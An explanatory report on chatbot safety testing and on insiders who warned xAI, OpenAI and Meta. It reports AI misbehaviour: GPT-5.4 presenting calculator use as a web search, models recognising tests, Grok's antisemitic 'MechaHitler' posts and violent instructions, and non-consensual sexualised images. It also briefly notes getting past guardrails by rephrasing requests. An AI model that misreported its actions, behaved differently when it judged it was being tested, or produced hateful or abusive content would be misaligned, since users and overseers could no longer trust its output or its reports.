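# Internal warnings about deployed AI chatbots, and the critics who were overruled or fired

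## How a chatbot is released, and who inside the company sees its failures

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are among the best known. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, the kind of system these products run on, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Chatbots invent facts, insult people and occasionally give dangerous advice. The people who build and test them often see such answers before the public does, and some have warned their employers. The companies acted on some warnings and overruled others. Some of the people who gave warnings lost their jobs, often for disputed reasons.

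This report covers only deployed chatbots, meaning conversational systems that people outside the company can already use, even in a limited release. It covers image generators only if users reach them through a chatbot. One example is Grok, whose "Imagine" tab turns typed words into pictures or video, according to *Grok by xAI*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families.

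### From raw text to a public product

Every chatbot starts as a language model. Engineers run very large amounts of text through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly. Because engineers do not write down how it should answer, nobody has a list of what it will do, and someone has to ask it a given question to learn how it responds. The people who have read its answers therefore hold much of what the company knows about the chatbot.

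The next stage is post-training, in which human ratings and reward signals shape how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight engineers give each one decides much of the chatbot's character. Anthropic's notes on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) outline the same sequence, with a written "constitution" stating the values that post-training should produce.

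Many of the ratings come from people whose job is to read answers. Google has raters, and xAI has "AI tutors", whom Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026) defines as specialists who review the model's outputs and give feedback to train it. The lawsuit is on behalf of Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who, according to the complaint, built the company's rating platform. Tutors follow written instructions. Business Insider's *Inside Grok’s war on woke* reported that one xAI training document listed "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" as things to look out for. Raters therefore see many raw answers and the part of the rules that concerns them, but they do not necessarily learn whether a fault they marked remained in the released product.

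Before release, the company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it places before every conversation and can change without retraining the model. When OpenAI had to correct a faulty update in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. The rollback to the previous model began on Monday and took around 24 hours. System prompts can also cause problems. The same update had gone out with one that had "unintended behavior effects", according to OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

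A guardrail is any measure meant to stop harmful output, such as training the model to refuse, an automatic filter or a rule on what customers may do with the product. The same model can be released with different guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards, and that the version for general use has additional ones that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Developers use several guardrails together because none is reliable alone. Users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

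Policy staff write many of these rules, so they know what the chatbot ought to refuse, but not necessarily how often it does. When a former employee claims that a company "removed guardrails", it matters what the company changed. Weakening a filter, adding a line to the system prompt and changing a reward signal are different decisions, possibly made by different people, and they leave different records in the company's files.

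The next step is testing, which includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. OpenAI uses both its own staff and outsiders for this, at least for its most advanced models and for products that bring new risks. It also runs evaluations, which put prepared questions to the model and score the answers. In May 2025 the company also described informal "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend considerable time talking to a new model, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company studies their ratings and usage. Because a red-teamer sees transcripts, an engineer sees a table of scores, and whoever runs the A/B test sees averages, they can honestly disagree about whether the same model is ready.

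The launch review is the internal decision on whether a model or feature is safe enough to release, and some test results count more than others in it. At OpenAI in the spring of 2025, safety evaluations could block a launch, and they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track overall progress. A tester who disliked the chatbot's manner might have had only her own judgement to set against other people's good scores. OpenAI has since committed to letting such concerns block a launch. A review can also end in a refusal, as in April 2026, when Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead. A rater or red-teamer may never learn why a launch did or did not go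 ahead.

After release, monitoring staff work with real conversations, though much of this work is automatic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from inside OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. An AI model did the grading, and the researchers published only aggregate figures. At xAI, by contrast, staff suddenly had to listen to lewd conversations between Tesla occupants and the car's chatbot, according to a manager in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Staff who review conversations directly know what users ask for and what they get, which raters and red-teamers can only guess.

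### Why a test can miss a fault that users meet every day

Take an invented example. A chatbot gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, and people hold a million conversations with it each day. The harmful answer then appears about 100 times a day (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000). Before release, the company had tested the chatbot in 1,000 conversations of the same kind. The chance that any one conversation passes without the harmful answer is 0.9999, so the chance that all 1,000 do is

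0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905

So about nine times out of ten, the fault doesn't appear in the test. The team would have to run roughly 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, and they could easily dismiss a single occurrence as a fluke. A million conversations a day is also a modest assumption, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

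The gap in scale is just as wide in practice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day for deployed models. They also drop the simplification that every conversation carries the same risk. If query number *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing the harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer in *n* queries is

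1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of a chatbot's total failures often comes from the few queries most likely to cause them. A test that leaves those queries out will make the product look safer than it is, however carefully the engineers score the rest. A red-teamer who has found one dangerous phrasing therefore has information that the average score doesn't show.

Larger tests can detect rarer failures, but they still miss some. OpenAI now takes recent real conversations, deletes the old model's answer and has the new model answer instead, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a harmful answer that occurred once in 200,000 messages would reach users five times a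 day.

Forecasts can also be wrong for reasons other than sample size. Williams and colleagues used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their largest miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2 after release, about 21 times as many. They attributed the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, and the median forecast across several GPT-5 models was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4 the method, one of the more realistic tests that a company has described in public, did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates.

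Models can also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that when researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost every time and real conversations as tests only 5.4 per cent of the time. A model that detects a test may not behave as it will with customers.

An internal warning may be right even if the company answers it with clean test results. A single alarming transcript shows that the fault exists, but not that it is common. Measuring real conversations, which the company holds, can settle how common it is.

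### What outsiders can find out for themselves

Anyone with an account can check what a chatbot says. For example, Common Sense Media needed no help from inside xAI to document explicit role-play by Grok's companion characters in *Grok and @grok on X*.

It is harder to establish how often a chatbot gives a certain kind of answer, because companies usually cannot share their users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to its release. They had five OpenAI models write new answers to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. Ninety-five per cent of the estimates came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough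 to tell a very rare fault from a common one but not to make finer distinctions. The errors were much larger for faults in longer tasks where the model uses tools. Sheahan and Carroll could check their estimates only because they had access to OpenAI's own data, so an outside auditor could use the same method but would not know how accurate the results were.

Using a chatbot doesn't reveal which tests the company ran, what the results were, who had read them, or who decided to launch. Companies publish some of this information, as OpenAI did in May 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that they have incentives to keep other important information proprietary. For what companies don't publish, the public depends on employees who talk, leaked files, or lawsuits in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Each insider knows only part of what happened. An AI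 tutor knows about the chatbot's answers but usually little about the launch decision, while the reverse may well be true of a senior executive.

### Critics, whistleblowers and retaliation

An internal critic is an employee or contractor who tells the company that its chatbot is unsafe. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. One person can be both, but a tester who says in a meeting that the new model feels slightly off is an internal critic and not really a whistleblower. The law may treat her remark differently from a formal report.

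A warning is overruled when the company hears it and does not act on it, and a critic is fired when the company ends their employment, whatever reason it gives. Either can happen without the other. A critic whose warning was overruled may stay for years or resign, and a company can act on a warning and still fire the employee who gave it. Overruling a warning is not in itself misconduct, because launch reviewers have to weigh conflicting evidence and will often reject somebody's objection. Their decision should be judged by what they knew at the time and how good their reasons were.

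Retaliation means punishing a worker for making a report. A retaliation claim requires a report that the law protects, a punishment, and a causal link between them. In Kim's lawsuit, his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, allege that he made reports to colleagues and executives from December 2024 onwards, that he was fired in September 2025, and that he would have kept his job if he had not made the reports.

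It is generally hard to prove that a company fired a critic because of a warning. Dates and e-mails can document the warning and the firing, but only a few managers may know the motive, and they can point to poor performance or a breach of confidentiality. If the chatbot later fails in the way the critic predicted, the failure supports the warning but is weak evidence of why the company fired the critic.

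## Warnings about hateful, biased and dangerous answers: the case of Grok

Devin Kim filed his lawsuit in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026. It concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. People use Grok in its own app and on X (formerly Twitter), where anyone can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply. xAI merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. The AI company was called xAI when Kim worked there and has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceX SI.

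Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight wrote the complaint that opened his lawsuit. It gives only his side, and so far only his word supports its account of conversations inside xAI. But Grok's worst answers were public, and xAI explained some of them in detail, so outsiders can compare what Kim says he warned about with what happened later.

### Kim's warnings about weapons and bias

Kim joined xAI in April 2024 from Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. At Scale, he had led a project that helped OpenAI train systems to detect violent and pornographic material. Before taking the job at xAI, he asked to discuss safety with Guodong Zhang, one of its founders, and Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser. xAI had about thirty employees at the time, and Kim reported directly to Musk. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, and Jimmy Ba, another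 founder, became his supervisor. Kim's team built tools including Nebula, which let researchers inspect a model's behaviour and follow its scores across evaluations. He was therefore closer to the test results than most raters, though he does not claim to have taken part in launch reviews.

He dates his first warning to the same month. xAI had just released an image generator for Grok, and Kim told Hendrycks and Ba that the company was giving AI safety too few resources and too little support. In January 2025 he warned Hendrycks first, and also Ba, that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed to Keiran Paster, who led one of the research teams, that xAI strengthen its evaluations of biological risk and train Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

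The two proposals depend on each other. In an evaluation of biological risk, testers ask questions that somebody would need answered to build a biological weapon, and specialists judge whether the replies contain anything usable. Without the evaluation, a company can't tell whether the refusal training worked.

Little public evidence supports the warning about weapons. Kim describes what Grok might do, but the complaint contains no transcript or test score showing that it did. His lawyers cite later scandals over hateful posts and sexualised images as proof that he was right, but no case of someone using Grok to build a weapon. The nearest public example dates from July 2025, when Grok posted detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and sexually assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. Those posts show that Grok could give instructions for violence, at least on X and during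 a malfunction. They are poor evidence about anthrax, because breaking into a home takes no specialist knowledge. The lack of a known incident doesn't refute Kim, since dangerous answers in private conversations may never become public. Systematic tests of what Grok refuses would be better evidence for or against his warning.

The bias study began around June 2025, when Kim and Hendrycks set out to measure Grok's political leanings and whether it treated racial groups differently. Kim says he first got Paster's approval because the topic was sensitive at xAI, whose tutors already had written instructions to look out for "woke ideology". Researchers usually test for this kind of bias by asking the same question many times, changing only the group it mentions, and comparing the answers. Kim does not give his method or figures, or name the groups that Grok supposedly favoured. He says the early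 results pointed to biases that called for better training, and that he told Ba so directly.

### How Ba allegedly responded

Kim alleges that in the autumn of 2024 Ba called it inevitable that "AI will kill us all anyway" and wanted only to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as fast as possible. When Kim, Hendrycks and others raised faults in the model, Ba allegedly answered that "AI safety is useless". He also allegedly showed no concern when Kim suggested that Grok might help somebody develop anthrax.

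In July 2025, as xAI prepared to release its next model, Grok 4, Ba allegedly resisted guardrails that Kim and others had recommended. Kim does not specify which ones, and Ba may or may not have had good reasons. A manager could reasonably object to guardrails that make a chatbot refuse ordinary questions, for example. Kim does not report that Ba made this argument, but Kim is criticizing Ba and might have left it out.

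A more serious allegation concerns Grok Code 1, a model for writing software. According to the complaint, around August 2025 Ba misrepresented features of the model to escape tests that European law required, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a weak one, and Musk eventually had to step in. Kim's lawyers do not name the law, though the European Union's AI Act had begun to apply to developers of general-purpose models that month. They also do not explain what Ba misrepresented, to whom, or what Musk did. Kim does not say that he himself complained, so the episode, if true, is evidence of Ba's attitude but not an example of Ba overruling a warning.

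Kim portrays Musk much more favorably, saying that he expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba disregarded him. But Kim's lawyers also say that Musk wanted Grok to reject whatever he considered "woke", and that the company's pursuit of this aim led to Grok's most notorious public failure. Both claims could be true, because an owner can sincerely want safety tests and also want a political tone that makes them harder to pass.

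### How Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler"

xAI had already had trouble with changes to Grok's instructions. In February 2025 one of its engineers told the chatbot to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without any prompting and questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. The company blamed an unauthorised change for the May answers. X users, not xAI's staff, were the first to notice the problem in both months.

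On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to PolitiFact, the company revised the chatbot's public system prompt over that holiday weekend. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of CivAI, a non-profit that educates the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change came on Monday 7 July. In the new prompt, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them.

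A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The company's statement, preserved in xAI's *groks instructies* (Dutch for "Grok's instructions"), describes it as an update to the code that handles a post before the @grok bot's language model answers it. The update unintentionally added eleven lines of instructions that xAI no longer meant to use to what Grok received. Some were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. Others told Grok to be unafraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post, and to answer like a human and keep things engaging.

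The next day Grok produced a long series of antisemitic posts. It accused an account called Cindy Steinberg of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and commented on the account's surname. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the matter, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its Nazi references came without any such prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

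Staff noticed the answers on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. By then, the old instructions had been active for roughly 16 hours. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the public system prompt that night, according to The Decoder, and for a while Grok replied only with images.

xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. They blamed three of the old lines, those about offending people, reflecting the tone of a post, and sounding human and engaging. They deleted the whole set, replayed the threads that had led to the worst answers, and added checks before future releases. On 9 July, the day he announced Grok 4, Musk had written that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company apologised late on Friday 11 July.

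### Why a few lines of text had such an effect

Engineers can change a system prompt without retraining the model, so a new version can affect every user's next conversation as soon as it is saved. Hansen made the same point to Fortune about the July revision.

The effects are hard to predict because a language model does not carry out instructions as an ordinary program does. It predicts the next word from all the text it is given, including the system prompt, the thread and the user's question, so the effect of one line depends on the rest of the text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". An instruction to reflect the tone of a post is sensible under a question about football, but under a racist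 post it amounts to an instruction to be racist, and the instruction to write an engaging reply adds to this effect. xAI found that the old lines made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused to join in. Grok's replies then became part of the thread, so later replies could build on them.

Testing every possibility is impractical. Engineers who want to know which of eleven lines cause a fault, alone or together, have

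2^11 = 2,048

combinations to choose from, since they can keep or drop each line. If they tried each combination on 1,000 different threads, they would have to check about two million replies. In practice they test the complete prompt on a sample of posts and hope that the sample resembles real use. xAI says it does this for @grok, with posts that represent the range of personas on X. But in July, on the company's account, a change in surrounding code altered the text that Grok received. The engineers may simply not have thought of it as a new prompt that needed the full set of tests.

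Soon afterwards, Grok 4 could answer "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found jokes about the events of 8 July. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI acknowledged both faults in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, and it changed the prompts again. The official prompt had included no instruction to consult Musk's views, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. But it did allow "politically incorrect" statements, a permission that xAI had just removed for the older Grok 3.

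### Two explanations of the same posts

Lily Lim, then xAI's head of legal affairs, gave Congress the company's explanation in an August 2025 letter that Jewish Insider obtained. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that xAI had not changed the model's parameters or training data, and that the fault lay only in the software connecting Grok to X. She also assured Congress that xAI runs extensive evaluations before any update.

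In the complaint, Kim's lawyers blame clumsy instructions rather than bad code. They say xAI wrote the instructions to counteract a possible bias in its Grok 4 models. According to them, Kim had told Ba that Grok discriminated against some racial groups and favoured others. They say xAI could have retrained the model to remove that bias, but instead tried to cover it with new instructions, which made Grok's answers far worse.

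Both sides agree that instructions set off the posts, but they disagree about whether xAI meant those instructions to be active and whether the trained model was already at fault.

On the first point, the public record partly supports both accounts. xAI deliberately told Grok to be willing to make "politically incorrect" claims shortly before the posts appeared, and it withdrew that line on the day it shut the bot down. Both facts fit Kim's account. The posts also fall within the 16 hours when the old instructions were active, which fits xAI's. If Hansen is right that the public prompt changed on Monday, the two changes came within a day of each other, so the timing alone can't show which one caused the posts. The ablations could, but xAI ran them itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Somebody at xAI must also have written the lines that came back by accident, intending Grok to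 follow them.

On the second point, Lim answers a narrower question than Kim raised, because a model that did not change in July could still have been biased in June. Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer, who led the letter from the House of Representatives, had asked why a reasonable observer should not blame the training data. Their question was fair, because an instruction to reflect a user's tone cannot supply antisemitic jokes that the model has never learned. Hall told NPR that developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Most chatbots have presumably absorbed some antisemitic material this way, but that doesn't mean they all discriminate systematically in ordinary answers, as Kim says Grok did.

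The dates also pose a problem for Kim's version. His lawyers connect the posts with Ba's resistance to guardrails for Grok 4, but Musk announced Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. If the bot was still running on an older model, guardrails missing from Grok 4 cannot have caused its behaviour. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested that the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. That would resolve the problem, but it is hard to reconcile with Lim's statement that the underlying model was unaffected. xAI's release records should show which model was running.

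Kim's warning about bias is the one that most closely matches a later event. He says he told Ba that Grok treated racial groups differently, and within weeks Grok was attacking people with Jewish surnames. But Kim does not claim to have predicted antisemitic posts, and his lawyers give no precise date for the conversation with Ba. His study was also about a consistent bias in Grok's answers, while the later event was a sudden outburst on X, and a chatbot can have either problem without the other.

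In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked xAI whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any sign that Grok might produce antisemitism and, if so, why it had released the updates anyway. They also asked whether xAI had followed a different process in July. Kim's early results, if he describes them accurately, would be relevant to xAI's answer.

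### Kim's report and his firing

After the July posts, Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He helped collect data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and continued the bias study. He says he confirmed that the newest Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of its initial training, and that he began working on solutions. Around August he sent a written report to the legal department. He shared the findings with Zhang, who was leading model development, and Alex Pan of the safety team. Ba received a copy.

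He also presented the findings to Lim, the lawyer who was writing to Congress at about the same time. In her letter, she promised that xAI treated harmful biases as "failures to be eradicated". It is unclear whether she wrote it before or after she heard from Kim, so the letter is not evidence that she ignored him.

xAI did not simply brush this warning aside, even on Kim's own account. Paster had approved the study, the company let Kim work on safety full-time, and its lawyers and Musk heard his results. On Friday 12 September 2025 Kim gave Musk a progress report. Musk allegedly told him that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks were planning a demonstration for the following week.

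Ba fired Kim on the evening of Monday 15 September. According to the complaint, he took Kim to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out" and proposed that they part ways. Kim called Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call, repeated that Kim was fired and left. A human resources employee took Kim's laptop and escorted him out. Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and told Kim afterwards that Ba kept changing his reasons. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no answer.

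Kim's lawyers treat the changing reasons as a sign that Ba was hiding the real one, which they say was retaliation. They also write that Ba made and withdrew several false accusations during the meeting, but they don't say what the accusations were, so it is hard to judge whether he had an honest complaint about Kim's work. They further claim that xAI fired Kim partly to avoid giving him shares that had not yet vested. That might be a breach of contract, but it would not necessarily be punishment for a warning.

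The firing also came during large job cuts. According to Business Insider, at least 500 workers lost their jobs in a round that began on 12 September. Membership of xAI's internal Slack messaging system fell from more than 1,500 to about 1,000 that day and to around 900 by 16 September. The company was cutting data annotators, who used the rating platform that Kim had built. Kim had moved to the safety team by then, and he says the reason Ba gave him concerned the project. Both points count against any argument by xAI that his departure was part of the same cuts.

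Hendrycks could be an important witness, because he received several of the warnings, was on the phone during the firing and heard Ba's reasons later. But he has a stake in the dispute, since Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded, in June 2026. Kim's lawyers mention "others" at xAI who also argued for better safeguards, but they don't name most of them or describe what they proposed. The lawyers also say that most of the safety team left after Kim did, but not why, and xAI lost many people in this period. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that half the founders, the general counsel and the chief financial officer had left by February 2026. Ba left that month and now works at the University of Toronto, according to Mint.

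xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the lawsuit, as The Spokesman-Review noted in June 2026. By the end of October the press does not seem to have reported a reply from Ba or a ruling by the court. Kim wants a jury trial, compensation and punitive damages. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned flotation on the stock market, the largest ever, which brought the case far more attention than an ordinary employment dispute receives. The timing may well have been tactical, though that has no bearing on whether his allegations are true.

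### The sexualised images of early 2026

About four months after Kim was fired, Grok caused what Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) described as a global uproar. It was being widely used to remove or change the clothes of real people in photographs. Kim's lawyers say some of the images showed children, and they call his earlier concerns "remarkably prescient".

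Only one warning in the complaint is linked to images. Kim raised it in December 2024, after the release of an image generator, and it concerned the resources that xAI devoted to safety. He does not say that he foresaw sexualised pictures of real people or asked for a guardrail against them. A larger safety team might have caught the problem earlier, but it might equally have spent its time on biological weapons, the danger that Kim emphasised in the following months.

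xAI responded in mid-January 2026, after some delay. It restricted image editing in Grok and stopped users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothes "where it's illegal", according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker's lawsuit*. The qualification made the guardrail depend on local law, so a picture that Grok refused to make in one country could remain available in another.

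Reuters tested the new limits in early February. Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters told it that the person had not consented. This is more damaging than failing to spot a disguised request, because the reporters had explicitly given Grok the reason to refuse. X and xAI did not address Reuters's detailed questions about the material.

Regulators in several countries opened investigations. Jon Ossoff and five other Democratic senators wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to object to Grok's use on the Pentagon's networks. They cited the images and the antisemitic posts of 2025 and asked what safeguards the department had, according to Jewish Insider. The images and posts came from different parts of the product, but a customer deciding whether to trust the company has reason to consider them together.

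The images also led to lawsuits against xAI and by it. A class action on behalf of minors alleges that xAI knowingly designed and profited from a generator that people used to make sexual images of children, according to *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), a page by Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that brought the case. In July 2026, xAI sued an American man for allegedly misusing Grok to make such material. It has also sued Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who had sued in New York over sexually explicit images of herself. xAI argues that its terms of service did not allow her to sue there. Clough (2026) reported in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* that a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss xAI's case against her on 20 October.

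SpaceX SI set out its fullest position on the images in London, in a written defence dated 29 October 2026. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, had sued over images that users made of her with Grok, including a video that showed her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". She claims misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and she blames the way the company designed and trained Grok. The company replies that it removed the video and other material that broke its terms. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining images as fictitious and made by AI, so the images did not intrude on anything private. It also denies breaching data protection law, arguing in part that it did not determine what users wrote in their prompts.

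Asato disputes that last argument by describing how the system works. She says the company admits that it rewrote users' requests and added graphic details, drew on images from across the internet, and published the results from an account it controls. If so, both the user and the company's software wrote the description from which Grok made the picture. As for the claim that nobody would take the images for real, a picture can humiliate the person it depicts even if everyone knows it is fake, and the court will have to decide whether privacy law protects her from that.

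Asato also wants an order that would force SpaceX SI to take "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her. The company says she is not entitled to one. Such an order would be hard to satisfy with a line in a system prompt. Engineers would probably need to block requests that name her, recognise her face in uploaded photographs and check finished pictures before Grok posts them. They would also have to keep testing all three measures as users looked for ways around them.

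## Warnings about sexual content and children

Before Grok's sexualised images caused an uproar in early 2026, staff at three other companies had warned their employers about sexual output. At Meta, child-safety staff objected in 2024 to plans for romantic chatbots. At OpenAI, a senior policy executive opposed an erotic mode for ChatGPT. An engineer at Microsoft found that an image generator in the company's Copilot chatbot added sexual and violent details that nobody had asked for. OpenAI fired the executive, for a reason she disputes, while Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have fired their critics.

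### Why the problem keeps coming back

Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes Meta's rules for its chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules run to more than 200 pages and define which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the chatbots.

These rules take effect largely through post-training. If they list a flirtatious answer to a 14-year-old as acceptable, a rater has no reason to mark it down, and training does nothing to discourage it. If users in a test also like flirtatious answers, the reward signals may even make them more common, without anyone telling the chatbot to flirt with children.

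The right answer also depends on the user's age, which the company often doesn't know. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you’re a teen* reports that the clues might include users' questions, writing style and choice of emoji. When the system is unsure, OpenAI applies the teenage version and lets adults prove their age.

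The system makes mistakes in both directions. At times it took minors for adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the number of minors whom ChatGPT treated as adults would be

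0.12 × 100,000,000 = 12,000,000

The figure of 12 million probably overstates the danger, because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up automatically get extra safeguards, and many of the others would never look for erotica. But if only one in ten of the 12 million looked for it, that would still be 1.2 million minors.

LiFO's *ChatGPT*, a Greek news report from March 2026, puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million, of whom about 800 million would be adults. Suppose, for illustration, that the system also makes the opposite error and mistakes 1 per cent of these adults for minors. It then puts 8 million adults in the teenage version. With the 12 million minors it misses, that makes 20 million errors among 900 million users, so the system is right 97.8 per cent of the time. At a launch review, an engineer could truthfully report that figure while a child-safety specialist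 truthfully objected that 12 million minors were getting through.

An age-detection system typically gives each account a score, and the company restricts accounts that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more teenagers but also restricts more adults. Because there are eight adults for every minor, an extra percentage point of error affects 8 million adults, compared with 1 million minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users stuck in the teenage version who worry that proving their age would invade their privacy. Asking everyone for an identity document would probably reduce the number of teenagers missed and adults restricted, but it would invade every user's privacy.

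Companies also expect romantic and sexual features to increase use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that erotic content would help growth and revenue, according to the Journal. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, feared that sexual interactions could become the main thing teenagers did with the company's AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. These are expectations rather than measurements, but the potential audience is large. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward J. Markey's office cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion. A policy specialist who objects to such a feature is therefore asking colleagues to give up growth and adults to give up something many of them want.

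### What Meta's rules allowed

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's standards, which allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the chatbot could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play or describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. But the standards allowed compliments on a child's attractiveness, and one of Meta's sample answers was addressed to a shirtless eight-year-old.

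The standards described what Meta would tolerate, not necessarily what it preferred. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up false stories about public figures if it added a disclaimer. Other parts were more restrictive. If a user asked for a picture of a topless Taylor Swift covering her breasts with her hands, Meta's assistant could instead respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

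Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Spokesman Andy Stone said the company had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to provide the new version.

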